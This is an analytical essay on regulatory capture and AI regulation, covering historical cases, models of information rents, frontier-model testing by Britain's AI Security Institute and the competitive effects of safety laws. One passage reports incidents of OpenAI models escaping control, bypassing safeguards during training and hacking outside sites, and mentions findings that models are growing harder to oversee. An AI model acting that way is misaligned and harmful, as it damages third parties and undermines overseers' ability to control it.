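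The members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics often cite as an example of capture, did not need persuading by industry, because Congress had ordered them to create a nuclear industry and their own reputations depended on its success. Industry influence is easier to show in the limit on liability for nuclear accidents than in the decision to permit the Fermi 1 reactor. The record of the commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is also disputed, and advocates of nuclear power accuse it of being so cautious that it made reactors unaffordable. The older commission is the more relevant warning for a government that hopes to win a technological race, because officials who badly want a new technology to succeed may be lenient with companies that have asked them for very little.

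### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin appeared in January 2009, and for the next sixteen years Congress passed no law specifically to regulate cryptocurrency. Federal agencies instead applied older laws on securities, commodities and money transfer. New York acted in 2015, when its Department of Financial Services, which now houses the DIGIT office for AI, introduced a special licence for virtual currency businesses. Some companies said applying cost around $100,000, and several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply. The licence gave customers some protection but also created a barrier to entry, whether or not anyone intended it to.

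Some leaders of the cryptocurrency industry asked for federal rules. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, supported a bill in 2022 that would have given authority over much of the market to the commodities regulator, which many in the industry preferred to the securities regulator. FTX collapsed that November, owing its customers about $8 billion. The industry remained influential in Washington after the scandal. Its largest companies were still worth a great deal, and they used that wealth to make the industry the biggest political contributor of the 2024 elections, according to *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025). In Ohio, groups funded by the industry spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of cryptocurrency, who lost his seat.

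In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange and a major donor. In July President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. The industry had wanted this law, which gave issuers a secure legal position but also required them to hold reserves against every token.

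This history is too recent to be settled, and the causes are hard to separate. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by about 11 points, so he might have lost even without the $40 million spent against him. Supporters of the stablecoin law say it protects customers who previously had little protection. The case still shows how fast a new industry can become powerful. Within two years of a major scandal, cryptocurrency companies were spending money to influence who wrote the rules, even though they lacked decades of close relations with a friendly agency.

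### Fertility treatment in Britain

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The act created an authority to license clinics and embryo research, and prohibited keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond fourteen days.

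Doctors and scientists were among those who wanted the law. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research had won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, and researchers responded by setting up a voluntary licensing body and campaigning for regulation instead of a ban. The act gave them legal security, so a suspicious observer could call this capture too. But it also gave patients inspected clinics, and it gave people who objected to embryo research a firm limit that only Parliament could relax.

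Several features may explain the better result. Religious groups and sceptical MPs were organised and paid close attention, so researchers were not the only organised group involved. Parliament wrote the most contentious limit into the statute. It also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and kept them a minority of its members. The authority gets most of its income from clinics' fees, which suggests that a regulator can take industry money without being captured if the industry does not also control its membership.

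The case has limits as a model for AI. IVF clinics in 1990 were few and mostly small, and none could have threatened to take a strategic technology to another country. The authority's 1990 law has also suited the industry less well since fertility treatment became a larger business. Clinics sell patients optional extras with little evidence behind them, and in 2023 the authority asked for stronger powers because the law gave it few ways to respond.

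### A race between learning and power

Across these cases, the age of the technology mattered less than how the companies were organised and what Congress or Parliament had told the regulator to do. This does not settle when a government should act. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. Policymakers do not know at first which rules would be best, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology. But as more people use it, the industry grows and gains political power, so by the time policymakers know which rules would be best, the industry may be able to block them.

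Callander lists what the industry needs for political power: many voters whose jobs depend on it, a message the public likes, money, and supporters in places where their votes count. He does not assume that a company with a large market value has political power to match. He also expects the first companies in the market to be the first in politics, where they can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Newcomers would then have a reason to copy that approach, since a company that does things differently is easier to regulate out of business. The industry might settle on the first method it tried even if a better one was available.

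His chapter contains no equations, but invented numbers can illustrate the race. Suppose that after *t* years a government has a 0.2*t* chance of knowing the right rule and a 0.9 − 0.15*t* chance of still being able to pass it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is the product of these probabilities.

| Years after the start | Chance of knowing the right rule | Chance of being able to pass it | Chance of both |
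|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The best time for the government to act is year 3, and even then it fails almost three times out of four. If it waits until year 5, it knows exactly what to do but can rarely do it.

Now suppose that everything happens twice as fast, so that the chances become 0.4*t* and 0.9 − 0.3*t*. The peak comes earlier, at 18 months, but is still 27%. In this example, speed alone doesn't change the odds, provided the government acts in time, but the balance between the two speeds does. If the government learns half as fast while the industry gains power at the original rate, the best moment is still year 3, but the chance of success falls by half, to 13.5%. Anything that slows the government's learning, such as companies keeping their test results private, lowers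 the chance of success in this way.

In practice, governments also have delays that do not shrink when technology speeds up. Suppose a bill takes a year to become law in either case. At the original speeds, the government should settle on a rule after two and a half years, and has about a 19% chance of success. At double speed, it should settle on one after a year, and its chance falls to 12%. Very rapid progress in AI could therefore hurt regulators even if they learned as fast as the industry grew.

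Some of the example's assumptions are doubtful. It gives the government one attempt, at a date chosen in advance. With the original numbers, a government that could recognise and pass the right rule on the day the evidence came in would succeed about 53% of the time. The example also treats a partly correct rule as worthless and does not allow for amendments. Finally, it treats knowledge and political power as independent, but a serious accident may increase both by teaching officials what went wrong and making voters angry about it. The political effect can be brief, as it was after FTX collapsed.

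Callander assumes that the industry's power grows and that the industry will use it against the public interest. But power can also decline, as it did when the airlines lost a fight in the 1970s that they had been winning since 1938. He also assumes that most learning comes from using the technology. He accepts that if researchers could discover the harms in a laboratory, governments should wait for them to finish before letting the industry expand. He cites his work with another economist, H. Li, in which more competition makes it harder to get companies to reveal what they know about dangers. Breaking up an industry's political power might therefore leave the regulator knowing less.

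### Acting early, or waiting to understand

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley described much the same race nine years earlier in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, with more attention to the law that slows regulators down. An American agency that wants to issue a rule must usually answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend its reasoning in court. Wansley (2016) argues that agencies can seldom do this for a new technology because the facts do not exist yet. They therefore wait, while start-ups that once had no lobbyists grow, form a trade association and get to know officials.

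Wansley adds that the public can become attached to a technology even if companies don't lobby. He asks readers to imagine that mobile phones turned out to cause cancer, which the evidence does not suggest. In the early 1990s, when only a few per cent of Americans had one, the government could probably have restricted them. Today phone owners would oppose a restriction. He is less sure that a government should act early to prevent this kind of attachment, because a later majority has a strong claim to decide for itself.

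Wansley proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments with it. When the experiments end, the agency must either propose a permanent rule through the usual process or lift the moratorium. In terms of Callander's race, the experiments speed up learning and the moratorium holds back the industry's power. Wansley admits that he cannot prove his general claims, and offers fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars as examples. What has happened with e-cigarettes since then partly supports him. The Food and Drug Administration extended its authority to them in May 2016, two months after his article appeared, so it was not too late to regulate them. But it let products already on sale stay on the market for years while manufacturers prepared applications, and by 2018 about a fifth of American high-school students were using e-cigarettes.

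Advanced AI fits this proposal badly in two respects. First, Wansley acknowledges that controlled experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, which are a main reason for wanting to regulate AGI. Second, his moratorium has to begin before the industry is entrenched, and it may be too late for that because AI companies already have lobbyists, campaign money and more than a billion users. Future kinds of AI system might still meet his conditions if regulators could act before companies sold them widely.

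The case for waiting is that early rules are guesses. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner argues that no lawmaker thirty years ago foresaw online shopping or the small businesses that would depend on the internet, and that confrontational regulation would have been disastrous. The lack of foresight is hard to dispute, but the claim of disaster is a guess about what would have happened, and it has little bearing on rules aimed at a few specific harms. A more cautious argument would be that governments tend to underestimate the harm early regulation does because nobody can count the products a bad rule prevented.

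California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, is an example of an early rule that might have aged badly. It would have covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains that both limits would have become easier to escape as training improved, a weakness that the New York and California laws share. Opponents criticized the bill for this weakness. But an early draft had also covered models with similar abilities, however little computation they needed, and legislators removed that wording. The flaw therefore did not result simply from acting before anyone understood the technology.

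Early action can also entrench companies, the same outcome that Callander and Wansley worry will follow when governments do nothing. The Civil Aeronautics Board entrenched 16 airlines. A rule that gives certain firms a valuable right creates a group that will fight to keep it. The Radio Act had a similar effect, even if Moss and Fein are right about the motives behind it. Acting early improves a government's chance of passing a rule, but it also increases the damage if the rule is wrong and the companies it benefits are strong enough to prevent its repeal.

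Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, propose a way between the two, in which regulators keep observing, learning and adjusting as the technology changes. This would suit AI well if regulators stayed free to adjust, but in Callander's race they lose that freedom as the industry grows, and each adjustment gives companies another occasion to lobby. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar problem in environmental regulation, where regulators often act only after companies have deployed a product widely and economic and political interests have formed behind it.

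The choice also depends on whether the harm from a mistake can be reversed. If a government regulates online shopping too late, it can compensate customers and correct the rule, so waiting to learn is often reasonable. That reasoning fails for irreversible harm, because the government would learn what to require only from the event it needed to prevent. People who expect AGI to pose dangers of this kind therefore have a strong reason to accept imperfect early rules. They also have a reason to prefer rules that yield information, such as a duty to report failures, over rules that decide which companies may compete, because a useless reporting duty wastes some money and staff time but gives no company a protected market to defend.

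## What happens when neither the companies nor the regulators understand the systems?

A duty to report failures is useful only if somebody knows that a failure has happened. Economists who study capture usually assume that the company knows an important fact and that the outcome depends on whether a regulator discovers it and passes it on. Frontier developers know many things that officials don't, but they cannot answer some basic questions about their own systems. Capture may work differently when neither the company nor the regulator knows the relevant facts.

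### Profiting from a hidden fact

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) set out the standard theory, which ties an interest group's power to the gap in knowledge between an industry and the legislature that oversees it. Stigler had explained influence by what a group stood to gain and how easily it could organise. Laffont and Tirole added that the kind of influence also matters, because a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed.

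The working paper behind the article, Laffont and Tirole (1988), sets out a model with a company, an agency and Congress. The company has either efficient or inefficient technology, and only the company knows which. Congress can see what the company spends but cannot tell whether high costs come from inefficient technology or a lack of effort. An efficient company can therefore pose as an inefficient one and keep the difference, which economists call an informational rent. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of which technology the company has. It can show Congress the proof or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

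Suppose Congress offers a fixed price of $100 million for a job, because that is what the work costs with inefficient technology. The company has technology that can do it for $60 million, so it gains $40 million by keeping this secret. If the agency finds proof of the lower cost, the company will want it to keep quiet. The company can offer officials future jobs, or refrain from criticising the agency in public. If such favours cost the company $2 for every $1 of value that officials receive, it can offer them at most $20 million worth. Congress can keep the agency honest by making a truthful report worth at least that much to it, and still benefit, because the report saves $40 million.

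Congress could also reduce what is at stake by reimbursing the company's actual spending instead of offering a fixed price. The company would then gain little by hiding its technology and have little reason to court the agency, but it would also have little reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture pushes governments toward weak incentives of this kind. In their view, open collusion is only the visible part of the problem, and the rules that governments adopt to prevent it are the larger part.

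In this model, a company tries to win over the agency only if the agency's silence would help it. A company with inefficient technology earns no rent whether or not Congress learns the truth, so it offers the agency nothing. Consumers who want more of the product have no influence over the agency either, because the agency can offer only silence and they do better when Congress is well informed. But a company and its apparent opponents can both benefit from silence. In one version, people living near a polluting plant want it to produce less, and Congress orders less when it is poorly informed. As long as Congress cannot close the plant, the residents and the company are what Laffont and Tirole call "objective accomplices".

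*A Theory of Soft Capture* describes how a company can benefit without offering the regulator favours or making threats. The regulator has to pay for its own investigation, while the company supplies less accurate information for free. Both prefer that the regulator pass on the company's information, because the regulator saves the expense and the company earns a higher rent.

All these arrangements require the company to know something about its technology. A company that doesn't know whether its technology is efficient cannot profit from misrepresenting it, and an agency that has learned nothing has nothing to conceal. *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures* makes the related point that whether the agency and the interest group share information determines how much room there is for capture and how much discretion a legislature should leave to the agency.

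### What the companies know, and what nobody knows

A frontier developer knows what data it used to train a model, what the training cost, which internal tests the model failed and what its unreleased models can do. These are ordinary secrets, and companies seem to be sharing fewer of them. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 points to 40, according to a summary by Product Impact Pod. Developers disclosed least about the most capable models, including how they tested those models for safety.

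Developers also usually know the most about their own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that another case emerged in September, in which an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The victim of such an attack may notice it, but the developer has the records showing which model was responsible and what it was doing at the time. In October Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing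 a model. A regulator that examines only finished products would miss risks at that stage.

Some facts are unknown even to the developers. Engineers choose a model's data and training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that produce the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to explain the behaviour from those numbers, but so far they can do so only in part. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from AISI, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It also found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

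If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its inner workings, people have to test it, and the tests have limits too. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The difference between these rates matters for policy because, if a model can manage one-hour tasks today, its successor a year later would manage almost three-hour tasks at the November rate and almost six-hour tasks at the February rate.

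By May, AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. Both new models succeeded at almost all of the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each one. Without that limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable figure, because when a model passes every task, testers learn only that its ability extends beyond the test.

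AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against companies that defend themselves. The gaps in testing are even wider for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, said that there was no standard process for testing how safely they act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made on the way, he told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

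A developer has a large say in whether it knows more than regulators or shares their ignorance, because it chooses which experiments to run. Suppose an internal study costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw. If the law requires companies to report known flaws, and a report would delay the product at a cost of $50 million, the expected cost of running the study is $16 million. An executive who thinks only about money will not commission it unless the flaw would cost even more if it came to light later. A reporting duty on its own can therefore encourage a company not to look for flaws, which lets it truthfully say that it has none to report.

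### Would the public be better off if nobody knew?

An example shows when shared ignorance protects the public and when it doesn't. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to require a safety test for a new model. The test would prevent $25 million in harm. It is equally likely to cost $10 million or $30 million, and the cost counts as a loss to the public whoever pays it.

A regulator who knows the cost requires the test when it costs 10, for a gain of 15, and skips it when it costs 30, so the average gain is 7.5. If only the company knows the cost, it can always claim that the test costs 30. A regulator who believes this never requires the test, and the public gains nothing. If neither of them knows, the regulator has to rely on the average cost of 20. Requiring the test then gains 5 on average, although half the time the test costs more than it is worth.

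In this example, the public does better with an ignorant company than with a knowledgeable one that lies and is believed. Supporters of the argument from novelty could fairly cite this result, but it depends on the regulator believing the lie. If the company always says 30, its claim carries no information, and a regulator who realises this can ignore the claim, use the average and gain the same 5. The public then loses only 2.5 from the company's secrecy, the difference between 7.5 and 5, which is also the most that a sceptical regulator should pay to learn the true cost in advance.

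Now suppose nobody knows the test's benefit either. The company studies it and estimates the benefit at 15. Since the average cost is 20, a regulator who accepts the study drops the test. If the true benefit is 25, the public loses 5 on average, even though the company hid nothing and may believe its own estimate.

The regulator doesn't have to accept the study. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the company's figure of 15, with 25 as the only alternative. The expected benefit is then 25 − 10*p*, which is more than 20 whenever *p* is below one half. So the regulator should still require the test unless it thinks the company is more likely right than wrong. The decision depends on how much it trusts the study, and a regulator without its own researchers has very little evidence for judging that.

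### The power to choose the questions

A company's study can understate the harm from accidents without containing a false statement. Suppose accidents would do 15 units of harm to the company's customers and 10 to everybody else. If the company studies only its customers, it will report 15. It might also test the model only on tasks that take an hour, when buyers will leave it working for days. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of time or data. A regulator who checks only the arithmetic will miss both problems.

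Companies can also choose which results to publish. Suppose the true benefit is 25, but any single study is equally likely to estimate it at 15 or 35. A company that runs four independent studies has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one result of 15, and it can publish only that one. At first nobody knew the true benefit, but now the company has an ordinary secret, because only it knows about the other three studies.

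The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about this sort of power than about hidden facts. They raised agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of 17 interviews, and companies' management of information in nine. The two are hard to separate in practice, but the difference suggests that secrecy is not the main way companies influence AI policy.

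AISI's plans show how such influence could arise without bad intentions. In October it announced that it would work with developers to establish good technical practice, which could later inform formal standards, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements. This is a reasonable way to begin, because developers have unique experience and AISI brings three years of its own testing. But a company that helps define good practice today may also be helping to write the standard regulators will judge it by. Outside evaluators also choose some of the tests, though often under contracts with the companies they examine.

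Governments, like companies, influence how the risks are framed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security. In Toh's view, this sidelined consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Campaigners and academics can also draw attention to different risks, and this may be easier when no company can give a definitive answer.

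Companies may also want to exaggerate a risk. If the true benefit in the example is 15 but a large company's study estimates it at 25, the regulator now requires a test that costs the public 5 more on average than it is worth. The large company might accept the expense of the test if a smaller competitor could not afford it. Companies can therefore use uncertainty about the benefit either to weaken regulation or to keep competitors out.

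### Where the expertise is

Officials need technical knowledge to notice that a study addressed the wrong question, and most people with that knowledge work outside government. About 63 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry and 32 per cent into academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Less than 5 per cent have gone into government in every year since 2010. Doctorates are an imperfect measure, because some excellent engineers never completed one, but those engineers are probably no more likely to work for the government than those with doctorates.

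The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is 1 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total nearer $15 million by including a government loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A bill in the House would raise the American centre's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

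Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. This might be the only realistic way to hire them, but it would also mean more people moving between government and industry.

Politics has also made it hard for the centre to keep leaders. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader.

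Even so, governments can understand these systems. Transformer describes the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their leading models in 2026, they listed several weaknesses that AISI had found but none from the American centre, which suggests that the difference in resources matters.

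In October the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory to guard against biological threats. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits should help the laboratory's scientists, but they will also make a public body depend heavily on products from companies whose risks the government needs to judge.

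The shortage of public expertise has led to a dispute about how closely lawmakers should work with industry. In April, Chalfant (2026) asked three people about this for *Debatable*, a feature in the news outlet Semafor. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-industry political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. He said that they understand the models in the most detail and that rules written without them would soon be obsolete. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence in government, said that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that governments were so far behind that they often did not know which questions to ask. He thought that they needed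 industry more than ever, but that campaign money and the revolving door had destroyed the trust this required.

The three disagree less than their language suggests. Hauser wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can. Leamer accepts that academics, officials and voters should have a part in setting safety standards. They still disagree about how far the companies' knowledge entitles them to shape the rules. Leamer's argument is strongest for facts that a developer has, such as how it trained a model and what went wrong. It is weaker for questions the developer cannot answer either, including whether the model will behave as intended in a situation nobody has tested. Developers still have an advantage there, since an engineer who has worked with a model for months will know where it tends to behave oddly. But that engineer's employer has a financial interest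 in the answer, and the uncertainty makes it easier for that interest to influence the answer.

Chilukuri's point about questions is the hardest for Hauser to answer. A government can order a company to hand over documents, but if its staff do not know that a certain kind of failure is possible, they will not request the records that would reveal it.

### Capture or honest mistake?

Officials this uncertain will make many mistakes, and some of those mistakes will save companies money. For example, both of AISI's estimates of hacking ability were too low. Low estimates make regulation look less urgent, which helps any company that wants to avoid it.

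The evidence still points to an honest mistake. AISI had nearly halved its estimated doubling time before the new models appeared, and it then announced that they had exceeded its figures. METR, a nonprofit that tracks AI performance on software engineering, found that this performance had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's February figure for hacking. An agency trying to protect developers would have had little reason to correct itself so quickly.

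Investigators could learn more from a longer record of mistakes. If an honest agency's mistakes favoured industry half the time, two in a row would do so by chance one time in four, and ten in a row about once in a thousand. Even ten would not prove capture, because honest people can share a bias. Most forecasters, for example, might underestimate a technology whose progress keeps accelerating, whoever employs them. Investigators should compare the agency with outsiders who had the same evidence but no ties to the industry. If the outsiders made the same mistakes, industry influence is probably not the explanation. Investigators should also check whether the agency ignored contrary evidence, and whether the company's internal records show that it knew better at the time.

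Some cases fall between capture and honest error. Suppose the company that valued the safety test at 15 sincerely believed its study, and the regulator dropped the test because of it. This would seem to be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, since the company's influence led to a bad outcome. Carpenter and Moss would probably not call it capture, because they require evidence that the industry acted intentionally. Intention is especially hard to establish when neither the company nor the regulator understands the system, because a company cannot knowingly mislead anyone about a fact it does not know, though it can avoid finding out.

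A recent American decision shows why a bad outcome is not enough to establish its cause. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The public lost a source of independent information, and critics feared that the government would suppress findings to please the industry. But according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the instruction came from officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and some in the government saw it as an attempt by his side to gain more control over testing. Meanwhile, OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's power.

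On that evidence, the decision looks more like the result of a struggle inside the government than of capture by AI companies. OpenAI's position does not prove that it was acting in the public interest, since a company might prefer a civilian testing body to security officials who could delay its products. The case for capture would be much stronger if records later showed that a developer had asked for the halt to keep a bad result from the public.

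## Would safety rules protect large AI companies from smaller rivals?

Critics say the largest AI companies ask for tests, audits and licences because they can afford them and newcomers cannot. Anthropic, the most frequent target, replies that the laws it has supported require very little of small companies. Anthropic is largely right about the American laws on frontier models passed so far. Its newer proposals go further, and their effect on competition would depend on where lawmakers set the thresholds and how they treated models that anyone can download.

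### How a cost becomes a barrier

Safety rules mostly add fixed costs, because testing a model takes about as much work whether it has ten thousand users or a billion. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 per cent of it on the rule, and one with $100 million spends 10 per cent. If the smaller company would otherwise have had a 10 per cent profit margin, the rule eliminates its profit. Investors who foresee this may never fund the company, so a rule can keep new rivals out of the market without driving any existing company out of business.

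Lawmakers can lift that burden by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A company that reaches this threshold then owes the whole $10 million, which is 2 per cent of its revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in annual sales to be as profitable as it was just below the threshold. Companies do respond to such thresholds. Several French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of French firms just below that size. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year would add $50 million to its annual revenue in less than two months, so the threshold probably matters less to it than to a slow-growing manufacturer.

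Waiting for approval can hurt a small company more than fees do. If it has enough cash for twelve months and spends two months waiting, it loses a sixth of the time it has to find customers, while an established rival keeps selling its previous model. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, made a similar complaint in August 2026 about proposals for a central body to test models before release. He called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

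The best-known cost estimates concern ordinary products that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality-management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose 40 per cent of its profit. Members of the study team replied that many companies already had a quality-management system. A company as large as Google could easily afford the costs in either estimate.

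Auditing a frontier developer can cost far more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If a law required every developer to buy that much evaluation, at $200 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 40 per cent of it. Anthropic chose this arrangement, and a small developer would need less, but the cost of compliance could vary widely if a statute requires an "audit" without defining it.

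### Where the law draws its lines

The three main laws on frontier models use different lines, and one of them is not yet in effect.

| Law | Training computation | Revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
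| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | No revenue line | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

In California, a developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only larger developers must publish a full safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A start-up can save money by copying from the frameworks its larger rivals publish.

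The European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can change the threshold, but the law does not exempt developers for having little revenue.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a promising start-up could raise in one funding round. The cost rises to about $140 million at 10²⁶ operations and $1.4 billion at 10²⁷. A $10 million compliance bill would add 71 per cent to the cost of the smallest of these training runs and less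 than 1 per cent to the cost of the largest.

### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

Invented figures can show how a barrier might arise, but not how large it would be. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some evidence, because it imposed similar duties on companies of very different sizes. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compared which outside technology companies more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began on 25 May 2018. The websites used these companies for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic.

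The websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. If one company grows to 40 per cent and the others shrink to 20 per cent each, the score rises 12 per cent to 2,800. In the GDPR study, the increase came mainly from vendors that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

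By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded, although they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators were watching most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found more lasting damage. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, in which case losing them was a benefit.

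The GDPR gave small companies little relief, so it is a better guide to Europe's compute threshold than to California's law. But the websites chose vendors that seemed safe to deal with under the new law, and an exemption for small companies would not stop AI buyers from doing the same. A hospital, for example, might prefer a company with government-approved audits to a start-up that the law had exempted from them.

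### From licences to fear-mongering

The accusation of capture became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, though he added that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with company leaders who wanted a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in October that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis disagreed, saying governments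 needed to begin discussing superintelligent AI well before it arrived.

These critics were objecting to licensing, which can keep a company out of a market altogether. By 2025 Anthropic was supporting laws that mainly required disclosure. That October Sacks, who was still in the White House, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. Amodei answered within a week that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense.

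Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because SB 53 still requires short reports and incident notices from small frontier developers. His point about customers holds for the thousands of start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for a start-up that trains a competing model, which is the kind of company an entry barrier would protect Anthropic from. Even so, SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping such a company out, because the law's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

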